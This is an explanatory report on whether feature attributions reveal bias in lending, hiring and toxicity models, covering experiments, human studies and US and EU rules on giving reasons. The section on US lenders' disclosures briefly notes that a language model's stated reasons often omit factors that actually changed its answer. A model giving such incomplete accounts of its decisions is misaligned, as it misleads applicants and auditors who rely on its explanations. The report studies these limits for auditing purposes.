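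*Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (2022) describes a method that needs only the inputs and the decisions, so an auditor can use it without access to the model. It measures the gap as the mutual information between group and decision, which is zero if knowing the decision doesn't help predict a person's group. With two equal groups, the maximum is 1 bit, and the loan example has about 0.19 bits. The method also measures how much each feature contributes to this total. Because it never changes an input to see whether the decision changes, it can't distinguish a feature that the model uses from one that is merely correlated with it.

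Ferrara's thesis includes another method for auditors who can see the inputs and the ranking but not the scoring formula. It tests whether group is still associated with the ranking after accounting for task-relevant features. The loan model passes if the auditor treats postcode as task-relevant, because northerners from both groups get the same decision, but it fails if the auditor leaves postcode out. The result therefore depends on which features the auditor counts as task-relevant, and the auditor cannot use a statistical test to decide that.

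### Who has the protected data?

For all of these audits, the auditor needs to know which group each person belongs to, even if the model doesn't use that information. A lender that deletes race from its records to avoid discrimination may therefore be unable to tell whether it discriminates. *Algorithmic Fairness* explains that US mortgage lenders must collect race, while credit-card issuers can't collect it directly. For fair-lending tests, card issuers estimate it from a person's surname and the demographics of the area where they live. These estimates are inaccurate for individuals.

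Errors in the estimates of group can make the gap look smaller or larger. If the estimates in the loan example were wrong for a random 20% of each group, the apparent approval rates would be 70% and 40%, a gap of 30 points instead of 50. If the auditor instead guessed group from postcode alone, every northerner would count as A and every southerner as B. The apparent approval rates would then be 100% and 0%, because the audit would be using the same field as the model.

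*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) describes the lack of data on protected class as a fundamental challenge for measuring disparity. If even a modest random sample of applicants reported their own group membership, the auditor could check how far estimates of group membership distort the measured gap. The lender could keep those answers from the people and the model making the decisions.

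## How well do attributions reveal bias in controlled tests?

To test whether attributions reveal bias, researchers need predictions whose bias they already know. They can measure the bias with swap tests or train a model to have a particular fault. They then check whether the attributions point to the problem, and whether people who see them notice it. Attributions have done well at picking out one model's biased predictions when researchers knew which words to examine. They have done much worse at comparing models, exposing faults that nobody suspected, and helping people correct a model's mistakes.

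### Identity words in hate speech detection

Wang and colleagues compared attributions with swap tests on online comments, using five language models to classify each comment as toxic or non-toxic. They trained two older models, BERT and RoBERTa, on labelled comments. The other three, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and two sizes of Qwen3 (4 and 8 billion), are general-purpose models that answered a yes/no prompt. Every comment mentioned a group defined by race (Black or white), gender (female or male) or religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish). The researchers left out comments with slurs, since a slur is a good reason to call a comment toxic.

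For each comment, they replaced the words that identify one group with words for another and measured how much the output changed:

unfairness = | p(original) − average p(swapped versions) |

where p is the probability of the class that the model originally predicted. If a model gives a comment about Black people a 70% probability of being toxic, and the same comment about white people 60%, the unfairness is 10 percentage points. On one of the two datasets, Civil Comments, BERT averaged 3.2 points for race and 0.7 for gender. Qwen3-4B averaged 2.6 and 2.4.

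The researchers then scored the words of the original comments with 16 variants of 11 attribution methods. They took the largest score of any identity word, ignoring its sign when comparing sizes, as the comment's reliance on group identity. A method does well if this reliance is high for the comments where swapping changes the output most. To measure this, they calculated the correlation between reliance and unfairness for each group and predicted class, then averaged the correlations without their signs. These are some of the results for race on Civil Comments:

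| Attribution method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring signs | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients, norm | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Gradient, norm | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient times input, norm | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Occlusion, which deletes words, worked best on BERT, and the size of the gradient worked best on Qwen3-4B. Occlusion's success isn't surprising, because deleting an identity word is similar to replacing it. Attention did better on BERT than its critics would expect, but it did poorly on Qwen3-4B. The general pattern also held on the other dataset, Jigsaw, and in a smaller sentiment test on 1,000 tweets that mentioned men or women.

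Kernel SHAP's poor results may be due to the settings more than to Shapley values themselves. On Qwen3-4B it took about a third as long as occlusion, which runs the model once for each word piece. Kernel SHAP therefore probably ran the model fewer times than there were word pieces to score, which would have made its estimates very noisy.

A method's faithfulness score did not predict how well it found bias. On BERT, DecompX, which tracks each word's contribution through the network's layers, did best on the deletion test, with a comprehensiveness of 16.1 compared with 4.5 for attention. But its correlation with unfairness was only 0.40. The deletion test covers all the words in a text, while an auditor looking for racial bias needs accurate scores for just a few of them.

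Gradient size was very good at narrowing down the predictions to check. When Wang and colleagues split Qwen3-4B's 4,000 predictions about race in half by gradient norm, the half with larger gradients had an average unfairness of 5.02 points and the other half 0.09. But some of this success may have little to do with race. When a model is almost certain of its answer, the gradient of the probability is close to zero, and swapping a word also barely changes the probability. Gradient size may therefore pick out uncertain predictions as well as predictions that depend on identity words. Ranking the predictions by the model's confidence alone would be a useful control.

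### The list of identity words

The procedure requires a list of identity words. Wang and colleagues' full list had 222 words for each gender. To test how much the list mattered, they calculated attributions using only a few pronouns, such as "he" and "her", but still measured unfairness with the full list. The results hardly changed, which should help auditors who can't think of every gendered word.

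But pronouns are the most obvious signs of gender, so even a short list that contains them is a good one. The experiment doesn't show what would happen with words that reveal group membership without naming it, such as those that point to a dialect, a neighbourhood or a hobby. Those words would be missing from both the swaps and the attributions, so the unfairness score would be too low. An auditor could find a high correlation between the score and the attributions and still miss the same bias with both.

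### Training a model to ignore identity words

Wang and colleagues also tried to reduce bias by penalising the model during training for high attributions to identity words. In BERT, a penalty based on integrated gradients reduced the racial gap in the share of toxic comments missed from 8.9 to 2.1 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.0%. The racial gap in overall accuracy rose from 1.6 to 3.3 points, even though this version was chosen partly to keep that gap small.

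This kind of training could make a model look fairer than it is, because it lowers the scores an auditor would read. In the retrained models, occlusion and most norm-based gradient methods could still pick out the predictions with the most remaining bias. Attention became much less reliable, especially when the penalty had been based on attention. An auditor should ask whether the developer used attributions in training and, if so, use a different method.

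### Why the scores can't rank models

A lender or employer often has several candidate models and wants the fairest one. Wang and colleagues tested whether attributions could identify it. They used seven versions of each trained model and four of each prompted model, most of them adjusted to reduce bias. They ranked the versions by average attribution to identity words on a small validation set, then compared this ranking with the versions' unfairness on the test set.

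The benchmark ranked the versions using swap tests on the same validation set, which had 500 comments for race or gender and 200 for religion. No attribution method matched the benchmark consistently. On the prompted models, the swap tests put all the versions in the right order. Ordering four versions correctly is a modest result, but the attributions didn't achieve it reliably and often took more computation than the swap tests.

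An attribution method can rank CVs perfectly by unfairness within each of two models and still rank the models wrongly. Suppose that hiring model A deducts 10 points for any gendered pronoun, plus 0 to 2 points for "she", depending on the rest of the CV. Model B deducts nothing for "he" and 0 to 8 points for "she". For CVs that contain "she", we compute the attribution score by deleting the word and measure unfairness by changing it to "he".

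| | Effect of deleting "she" | Effect of changing "she" to "he" |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 to 12 points | 0 to 2 points |
| Model B | 0 to 8 points | 0 to 8 points |

Within each model, the CVs with the largest deletion effects also have the largest swap effects. But if the extra deductions are evenly spread, the average deletion effect is 11 points in A and 4 in B, while the average swap effect is 1 point in A and 4 in B. Deletion therefore makes A look almost three times as biased as B, although A treats women and men much more alike than B does.

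Something similar may have happened in the experiment. Wang and colleagues suggest that methods for reducing bias also change the attributions, which makes attributions hard to compare across versions of the model. One of these methods trains the model on copies of each comment that swap the group mentioned but keep the same label. The model learns to treat the groups alike, but it could still treat any mention of race as a sign of toxicity, as model A does with pronouns.

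Swap tests can also miss gaps in error rates between groups. Training on swapped copies reduced BERT's average racial unfairness from 3.2 to 0.5 points, but the racial gap in missed toxic comments grew from 10.0 to 18.5 points. Wang and colleagues found that neither attributions nor fairness measured on the validation set predicted such gaps better than chance. An auditor who cares about error rates needs enough labelled cases to measure them directly.

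### Language models as judges of bias

Asking a language model whether a prediction was biased is much easier than computing attributions. Wang and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-4B's 4,000 predictions about race, using Qwen3-4B itself and GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, as judges. In one version, they asked the judge whether stereotypes or biases had influenced the prediction. In another, they asked it to list the five words that mattered most and counted the prediction as biased if the list included an identity word.

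| Way of flagging predictions | Number flagged | Average unfairness, flagged | Average unfairness, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, direct question | 86 | 0.065 | 2.59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, direct question | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3-4B, five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 |
| Upper half by gradient norm | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

Qwen3-4B's answers to the direct question were misleading. It flagged 86 predictions, all "toxic" verdicts, and swapping the group hardly changed any of them. It may have been reacting to offensive comments rather than to its own bias. GPT-OSS-120B did better, but it flagged only a tenth of the predictions, and those it did not flag still had an average unfairness of 2.35 points.

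The gradients have one advantage in this comparison, because they come from inside the model and the judges see only text. Both judges are also weak by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger one might do better. But any judge that can't run the model on a swapped comment has to guess how the output would change, while an auditor with access to the model can run it and see.

### Faults that nobody suspects

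Wang and colleagues knew in advance to look for race, gender and religion. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when the user doesn't know what to look for. They tested image classifiers, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They trained faulty models by adding a signal, such as a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background, to the training images of one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as sound if it moved fewer than 10%.

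On images with the tag, attribution methods such as integrated gradients highlighted the tag in both faulty and sound models. For the dog photographs, the researchers measured how closely the integrated-gradients maps resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag. The similarity was 0.79 for the faulty model and 0.77 for the sound one, so a user could not have told from the highlighting which model relied on the tag. None of the methods reliably showed when a model relied on the blurred background.

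A user who doesn't suspect the tag may never look at an image that contains one. On images without it, most methods gave fairly different maps for the faulty and the sound model, with similarities between 0.32 and 0.42. But a user normally has only one model, and a map of an untagged image gives no sign of the tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), published later, argues that some methods may nevertheless be able to detect unknown faults. Its measure is meant to compare all types of explanation. A detectable difference between models would help a developer who has a sound model for comparison, but an outside reviewer with only one model couldn't use it to learn what is wrong.

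Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only some participants about possible faults. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
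|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Tests of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The attribution maps made participants slightly more doubtful about the faulty model, but their median rating was still neutral, which wouldn't stop anyone from using it. The median fell below neutral only when participants were given both a warning and a method that tests for a concept the user names, such as the tag.

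These results are from image models, so they may not carry over to CVs or loan applications. Adebayo and colleagues cite similar work on text by Bastings and colleagues, who found that a method's success depended on the task and on the kind of shortcut the model had learned. If a hiring model relies on the word "she", that word resembles the hospital tag, because it is in one place and a reviewer who suspects the problem knows where to look. A formal writing style is more like the blurred background, because it is spread over the whole text and no single word stands out.

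### Which decisions did bias change?

An auditor with a limited budget might use attributions to choose which decisions to review. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, tested one way of doing this. Barach trained logistic regressions on the census income data and on the COMPAS data, not on data from a real hiring system, and treated a predicted income above $50,000 as an invitation to the next stage of hiring.

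Barach counted a decision as biased if it changed when the applicant's sex, race and age group were reset to fixed values meant to represent the favoured groups. One signal for finding such decisions was the protected fields' share of total absolute attribution. The table shows how often each signal ranked a changed decision above an unchanged one on the census data; guessing would give 50%.

| Signal | Correct rankings |
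|---|---|
| Size of the change in score after the reset | 96.3% |
| Closeness to the decision threshold | 88.3% |
| Membership of a disadvantaged group | 67.2% |
| Protected fields' share of the attribution | 26.5% |

A feature's share of the total attribution can mislead reviewers about whether it changed a decision. Suppose a hiring model deducts 5 points from every woman's score and accepts anyone with at least 60. One woman scores 20, and her attributions total 10 points in absolute value, so her sex accounts for half of them. Another scores 58, but she has many strengths and weaknesses, so her attributions total 100 points and her sex accounts for only 5%. Without the deduction, the first woman would score 25 and still be rejected, while the second would score 63 and be accepted, so a reviewer who started with the highest shares would look at the wrong case first.

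Barach concludes that raw attribution size is a poor signal for this purpose, but the signal that failed was a share of the attribution, not its raw size. Barach's equations show that, in a linear model with the favoured groups as the reference, the total attribution to the protected fields equals the change in score after the reset. An auditor can therefore still use the size of these attributions if they compare it with the applicant's distance from the threshold.

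The best-performing signal and the definition of a biased decision both come from the same reset, so the 96.3% mostly confirms that large changes in score are more likely than small ones to cross a threshold. Closeness to the threshold did almost as well without using any information about bias, so the same control would be useful in the hate speech study.

Most of the flagged decisions were also not cases of harm. The reset changed 8.0% of the decisions, but only 0.9% were rejections that became acceptances. Most of the others were people whom the protected fields had helped, which is surprising if the reset gave everyone the characteristics of the favoured groups. The size of the change was still useful for finding the harmed applicants. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest changes found 55% of these applicants, compared with 6% when reviewers chose cases by group membership.

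### How highlighted words affect reviewers

Many organisations rely on a person to catch a model's biased decisions. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether highlighted words help people do this. They recruited 600 people online and asked each to decide whether 14 short biographies belonged to professors or teachers. A classifier recommended an answer for each biography, and participants earned a bonus for correct answers.

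The researchers trained two logistic regressions that had no words in common. One used words relevant to the job, such as "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd". The other used words that predict gender, including pronouns, "husband" and "wife", but also "dance" and "engineering". They then chose biographies on which the two classifiers made the same recommendation with similar confidence. One group of participants saw the job-related words highlighted by LIME, another saw the gendered words highlighted, and a third saw only the recommendations. Because the recommendations were identical, any difference between the groups must come from the highlighting.

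| Person in the biography | Classifier's recommendation | Number of biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, teacher | teacher | 3 |
| Woman, professor | teacher | 3 |
| Woman, professor | professor | 1 |
| Man, teacher | teacher | 1 |
| Man, teacher | professor | 3 |
| Man, professor | professor | 3 |

The classifier was wrong about six of the 14 people, and all six errors fitted the stereotype of male professors and female teachers. A reviewer who could recognise these errors would have made the decisions fairer and more accurate.

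Participants who saw gendered words highlighted rated the classifier as less fair and rejected more of its recommendations than those who saw job-related words highlighted. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas article by Gallaga, reports a difference of 4.5 percentage points in the likelihood of rejection. But the participants who saw gendered words were no better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones, and neither kind of highlighting made final decisions more accurate than no highlighting.

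The highlighting did affect how errors were distributed between women and men. Schoeffer and colleagues measured fairness by comparing the two groups' error rates, separately for professors labelled as teachers and for teachers labelled as professors. People who saw gendered words highlighted went against the stereotype more often, for example by labelling more women as professors, whether or not this was correct. This narrowed the gaps in error rates. People who saw job-related words highlighted accepted more of the stereotyped recommendations, and the gaps became wider than with no explanation.

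In this experiment, leaving gendered words out of the explanation gave people false confidence. The classifier with the job-related vocabulary made the same stereotyped errors on these biographies, but its explanations looked reasonable. The researchers chose the biographies to produce this situation, so the study doesn't measure how often it occurs in practice. But it shows that a reviewer's sense of fairness can depend on the highlighted words even when the decisions are the same.

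Wang and colleagues' human study was more encouraging but much smaller. Six annotators read 48 comments about race, looked at attributions from six methods, and rated how far each prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. The correlation between their ratings and the measured unfairness was 0.43 for unsigned occlusion, 0.40 for attention, and only 0.12 for the norm of gradient times input, although annotators found that last method the easiest to interpret. Four of the six annotators found unsigned scores more helpful because they were less cluttered.

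The result may be better partly because these annotators were explicitly looking for racial bias, whereas Schoeffer and colleagues' participants were trying to identify occupations. The published comparison also has no group that rated the comments without attributions, so some of the correlation may come from the comments themselves. With only 48 comments, the differences between the better methods could easily be due to chance.

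### Data scientists' trust in attributions

Experts can misread attributions too. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine an income model trained on census data. The researchers had planted common problems in the data. For example, they had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing values with the average. Five participants used SHAP, and six used a generalised additive model, a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature.

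On average, participants noticed only 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Four of the 11 noticed something odd about the ages. Another saw that being 38 had the largest effect on predicted income and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Some participants trusted SHAP because it was popular and publicly available, without understanding what its values meant.

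The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for use as the others did. Overall, only 18.3% of participants gave the model a low rating for deployment, and 14.2% gave it a neutral one. Participants read the additive model's charts more accurately than the SHAP charts.

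One participant who saw the genuine SHAP charts checked only the fields named after protected characteristics and took them as a sign that the model had little ethnic or gender bias. Another who saw the same charts was suspicious because marital status was the strongest predictor. The second reaction was better, since Datta and colleagues had found that marital status contributed more than sex to the gap between men and women in census data.

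The survey is from 2020, and both the software and its users have changed since. But Kaur et al. (2024) cited several studies of practitioners and lay users as evidence that people misuse and over-trust these tools. This evidence doesn't rule out that attributions sometimes help experts. For instance, most of the 11 data scientists recognised that they couldn't improve the model from explanations of only 20 errors.

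### When to trust a highlighted word, or its absence

A highlighted gendered word is most useful as a reason to run a swap test. If LIME highlights "she" in a rejected CV and the score rises when the reviewer swaps all the gendered words, the reviewer has direct evidence that the model treats men and women differently. If the score stays the same, the model may be responding to pronouns in general, as in part of model A's deduction, or the highlight may be a false alarm.

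The highlight doesn't show whether the decision was wrong. A model can use "she" and still correctly classify a woman as a teacher, and rejecting its recommendation would then add an error. To correct a wrong decision, the reviewer also needs information about the person's work or qualifications.

The absence of gendered words among those with high scores is weaker evidence. It is some evidence against a gender effect if the reviewer has good reason to think the scores would have revealed one, for example because the same method detected a known gender bias in a similar model. Otherwise, the model may have a gender effect that the scores don't show. Two gendered words may each score low because the model can use either one, the developer may have trained the model to keep such scores low, or the information may be spread across words that look relevant to the job.

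People are especially likely to miss bias that works through such words. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) compared models that used a protected characteristic with models that used a proxy for it. Explanations helped people notice the direct bias but not the indirect bias, and made them more likely to agree with both kinds of biased model. Telling participants about the bias and the proxy helped. An employer could similarly show reviewers the model's error rates for women and men next to the highlighted words, and mark the job-related words that are much more common in one group's CVs.

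## Do attributions meet legal duties to give reasons?

A US lender that refuses an applicant must give specific reasons, or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a 1974 law against credit discrimination, and Regulation B, which sets out the details. Feature attribution is an obvious way to find the reasons when the lender uses a complex model, and it can meet the duty if the attributions accurately describe the decision. But lenders have some choice over which reasons to list, and even a correct list often doesn't help an applicant challenge the refusal.

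### What US lenders have to disclose

Under *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, a lender must notify an applicant within 30 days of receiving all the information it normally considers. If it refuses the application, it must disclose the principal reasons. The commentary sets no fixed number but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", even if the applicant can't see how they relate to repaying a loan. For example, if the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must include it.

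Copying a language model's stated reason for its decision into the letter risks violating the accuracy requirement, because stated reasons often omit factors that changed the model's answer.

The letter can still be very brief. A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". An attribution has a sign and a size, and the lender can leave out both. For a factor like debt, the applicant can usually guess whether more of it helped or hurt, but this is much harder when the model's score rises with a factor up to some point and then falls.

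Ranking fields one at a time can also produce a misleading list of reasons. Suppose a model takes 24 points off an applicant's score for her debts, spread evenly over eight debt fields, and 5 points for each of four other fields. Each debt field lowers her score by only 3 points, so the top four reasons don't include debt, although debt lowered her score more than the other four fields together. The lender can avoid this by adding up related fields before ranking them, but it then has to decide which fields belong together, and the commentary has no rule for that.

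The reasons must also come from the stage that the applicant failed. If she passes the model's test and a loan officer then refuses her, the letter must give reasons from the record the officer reviewed, so Shapley values for the model's score are irrelevant. If her score falls in a grey band and the officer then refuses her, the letter needs reasons from both stages. If one fact, such as a bankruptcy, led to an automatic refusal, the letter must name that fact. A Shapley value might give the bankruptcy only part of the credit, because it averages over orders in which other faults are counted first.

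Lenders often use a credit score from an outside company as an input to their model. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires them to disclose that score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit enquiries. Because these factors explain the score rather than the lender's decision, the commentary says that disclosing them does not satisfy the duty to give reasons for the refusal.

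### Two permitted comparisons

The commentary describes two ways to find the principal reasons when the lender uses a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. The principal reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below that average. Any other method is acceptable if its results are "substantially similar" to those of either method.

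The choice of reference can change the main reason for a refusal. In the loan model, applicants of type (1,0,1) are the only ones who just pass. Compared with them, applicant (1,0,0) falls short only because of his postcode. Compared with all eight kinds of applicant, his Shapley values are −17.5 for debt, −5 for postcode and +17.5 for income, so debt becomes the main reason. A lender worried about a complaint over postcode could choose the second comparison and list debt first in the refusal letter.

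Both comparisons assume that every factor has its own score, as on a scorecard where an applicant gets so many points for income and so many for length of residence. For a scorecard, interventional Shapley values give exactly the numbers that the commentary describes:

φᵢ = applicant's points on factor i − average points on factor i in the comparison group

A lender with a scorecard can therefore use SHAP to carry out either method by choosing all applicants or just-approved applicants as the background rows. But the 20 points that income and debt share in the loan model don't belong to either factor, so there is no exact figure to compare with the output of SHAP or LIME. The same is true of boosted trees and neural networks, and it is hard to say what "substantially similar" means for them.

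Refused applicants want to know why they fell short, and comparing them with just-approved applicants usually answers that better than comparing them with all applicants. A strict lender might refuse someone who is above average on every factor, and the comparison with all applicants would then produce no reasons. But the just-approved group can be small, and any weaknesses its members share with the refused applicant drop out of the list of reasons, as debt does for applicant (0,0,0). A lender should choose one comparison before seeing the results and use it for everyone.

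### How well the tools identified reasons

FinRegLab, a US research organisation, and researchers at Stanford tested explanation tools for lenders in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, first published in 2022. They applied tools from seven companies, along with open-source methods, to credit models ranging from logistic regression to boosted trees and neural networks. To test the reasons a tool gave for refusals, they changed the fields it had named and checked whether the predicted risk of default fell further than when they changed randomly chosen fields.

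Some tools identified fields that mattered to the decision, even for complex models. No tool was best on every test, and different tools could identify different fields for the same applicant. These results support using attributions in refusal letters, provided that the lender tests its own tool on its own model. Such a test shows whether the named fields affected the score, but not whether an applicant could act on them.

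Tools could identify fields associated with a disparity between groups, but dropping a few of those fields did little to reduce it. Software that searched automatically for alternative models reduced the disparity more. A lender whose tool is good enough for refusal letters may therefore still need another method to reduce unequal outcomes.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The CFPB published two circulars about lenders' reasons for decisions made with complex models. The 2022 circular warned lenders not to use an algorithm so complex that they couldn't give specific and accurate reasons. The 2023 circular warned them not to pick the closest item from a sample checklist if it wasn't the real reason. The CFPB withdrew both in May 2025.

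Lenders must still give reasons, because the circulars only interpreted that duty. The Federal Reserve's copy of the commentary, as amended effective July 21, 2026, still requires them to disclose the factors they actually scored and describes the same two comparisons. The requirements have no exception for complex models. But lenders have lost some guidance on how the regulator would apply the requirements to machine learning.

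The 2026 amendments did change the law on discrimination. Regulation B had referred to disparate impact, as the "effects test", since 1977, but it now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no such test. According to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), a lender that uses a neutral factor now violates the Act only if the factor works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender applies it with discriminatory intent.

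Suppose an audit shows that postcode produces the entire gap in approval rates between two groups. The lender would have had to justify using postcode under the old rule, but under the new one somebody has to show that the lender chose or used it in order to favour or exclude a group. Attributions can't reveal a motive, so emails and records of why the lender added the field would be much better evidence.

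The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on the proposal and acknowledged that most commenters opposed it. It based the change on what it considers the best reading of the Act's text. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in Washington, D.C., on May 27, disputes that reading. The Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. The plaintiffs argue that the Supreme Court in *Griggs* treated the same phrase as covering effects, and that Congress had *Griggs* in mind when it expanded the Act in 1976. They also point out that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the Act to intentional discrimination. Failed bills are weak evidence of what an older law means, so the argument from *Griggs* seems stronger.

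Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, sell analyses that help lenders find discrimination in their models. SolasAI's software was among the tools in the FinRegLab evaluation. Both allege that they have lost work because lenders see less need for it. They have an interest in saying so, since they must show harm to bring the case. But lenders probably are paying for fewer tests, now that the regulator says the legal risk no longer exists.

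The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit on October 29. Rouzer (2026) announced it in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs along with the Legal Defense Fund. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the suit as widening an "ongoing legal battle". As of early December 2026, no ruling had been reported in either case, and the new rule was in effect.

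### What bank examiners look for

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework in November 2026 for examining banks' use of AI, including in credit decisions. The framework uses the administration's term "Super Intelligence" for all AI, but the OCC (2026) explains in a footnote that the framework applies more to generative and agentic systems, and that an earlier bulletin on model risk covers other models. The framework is therefore more relevant to a bank that asks a language model to assess applicants than to one that uses boosted trees.

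Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework leaves banks' legal obligations unchanged and creates no enforceable standards. The framework states that a system's complexity and opacity may make an outcome harder to explain, and it includes explainability among the factors a bank could consider when classifying a system's risk.

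Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, considers the OCC's AI guidance for banks inadequate. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group objects that the guidance ignores the risk of models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason, and leaves banks to decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending. It also objects that the guidance omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks, and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

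The complaint about inconsistency has some basis. Under the framework's instructions to examiners, banks don't have to define a separate risk appetite for AI (how much AI risk they are willing to accept). But according to Morrison Foerster's summary, the framework also suggests that a bank's board may establish one.

Better Markets has also called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI, and for independent audits of lending models. Regulation B already provides most of what the first proposal would guarantee, although it lets lenders give reasons only on request. Independent audits would add more, because a refused applicant cannot check whether the stated reasons are the real ones.

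### The European right to an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. It also gives them the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether these rights amounted to a right to have an individual decision explained.

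In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on February 27, 2025, that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula, or a detailed description of every step in the calculation, would not be enough.

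The Court suggested that a company could meet the standard by telling people how far different personal data would have led to a different result. It also ruled that a company that wants to keep information secret as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

A bare table of Shapley values would probably not meet this standard, because most people couldn't understand it without knowing the reference. A short explanation based on the same values might meet it. The ruling doesn't require or forbid any particular method.

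Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive gives lenders a more specific duty, which applies from November 20, 2026. If a lender assesses creditworthiness by automated processing of personal data, the consumer can demand human intervention. The intervention includes a clear explanation of the assessment, with the logic and risks of the automated processing, and a chance for the consumer to give their own view. The consumer can also request a review of the assessment and the decision. Regulation B requires lenders to give reasons but doesn't give a refused applicant a comparable right to a review.

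Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers more kinds of decision. It applies to those that significantly affect a person and rely on certain high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring and credit scoring. The person can ask the organisation that made the decision for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so it could matter more to rejected job applicants than to borrowers.

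Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules on high-risk systems until as late as December 2027. The proposal kept the date for Article 86 but would delay the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, so it is unclear how useful the right to an explanation would be during the delay.

### Counterfactual explanations

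A counterfactual explanation describes how different data would have led to a different result, such as "you would have got the loan if your income had been £5,000 higher". The method became popular after a 2017 paper by Wachter and colleagues, who proposed it partly to help people contest decisions under the GDPR. Software usually finds these explanations by searching for the smallest change to a person's data that reverses the decision. The search needs only the model's inputs and outputs.

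Two such statements apply to applicant (0,0,0) in the loan model. She would have got the loan with stable income and a northern postcode, or with stable income and low debt.

She can't learn this from a list of attributions. When she is compared with the best possible applicant, her Shapley value for debt is three times the one for postcode, so she could reasonably conclude that debt matters three times as much. Debt does account for three times as many points in this comparison, but once she has stable income, a better value for either one is enough to get the loan.

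The software still needs a rule for which change is "smallest". Both changes that would get her approved alter two fields, so counting fields produces a tie. Ranking them by difficulty depends on whether she would find it easier to move house or pay off her debts, which the lender doesn't know.

A counterfactual also treats the fields as if she could change them separately. If she had to give up a permanent job to move north, she would lose her stable income when she changed her postcode. Karimi and colleagues therefore proposed recommending actions instead of altered data, using a causal model to predict what else each action would change. This gives better advice if the causal model is right, but the lender has to build one.

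### Can the applicant use the explanation to contest the decision?

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes recourse, such as advice on how to get the next loan, from contestability, which it defines as giving a person information they can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. The information must show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, but it doesn't have to prove that the decision was wrong.

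People who want advice usually need a different explanation from people who suspect discrimination. The first group needs to know what they can change, so developers often make the software ignore age, race and sex, which are the fields that matter most to the second group. A tool that gives excellent advice may therefore hide the best evidence for a complaint, even if nobody intends it.

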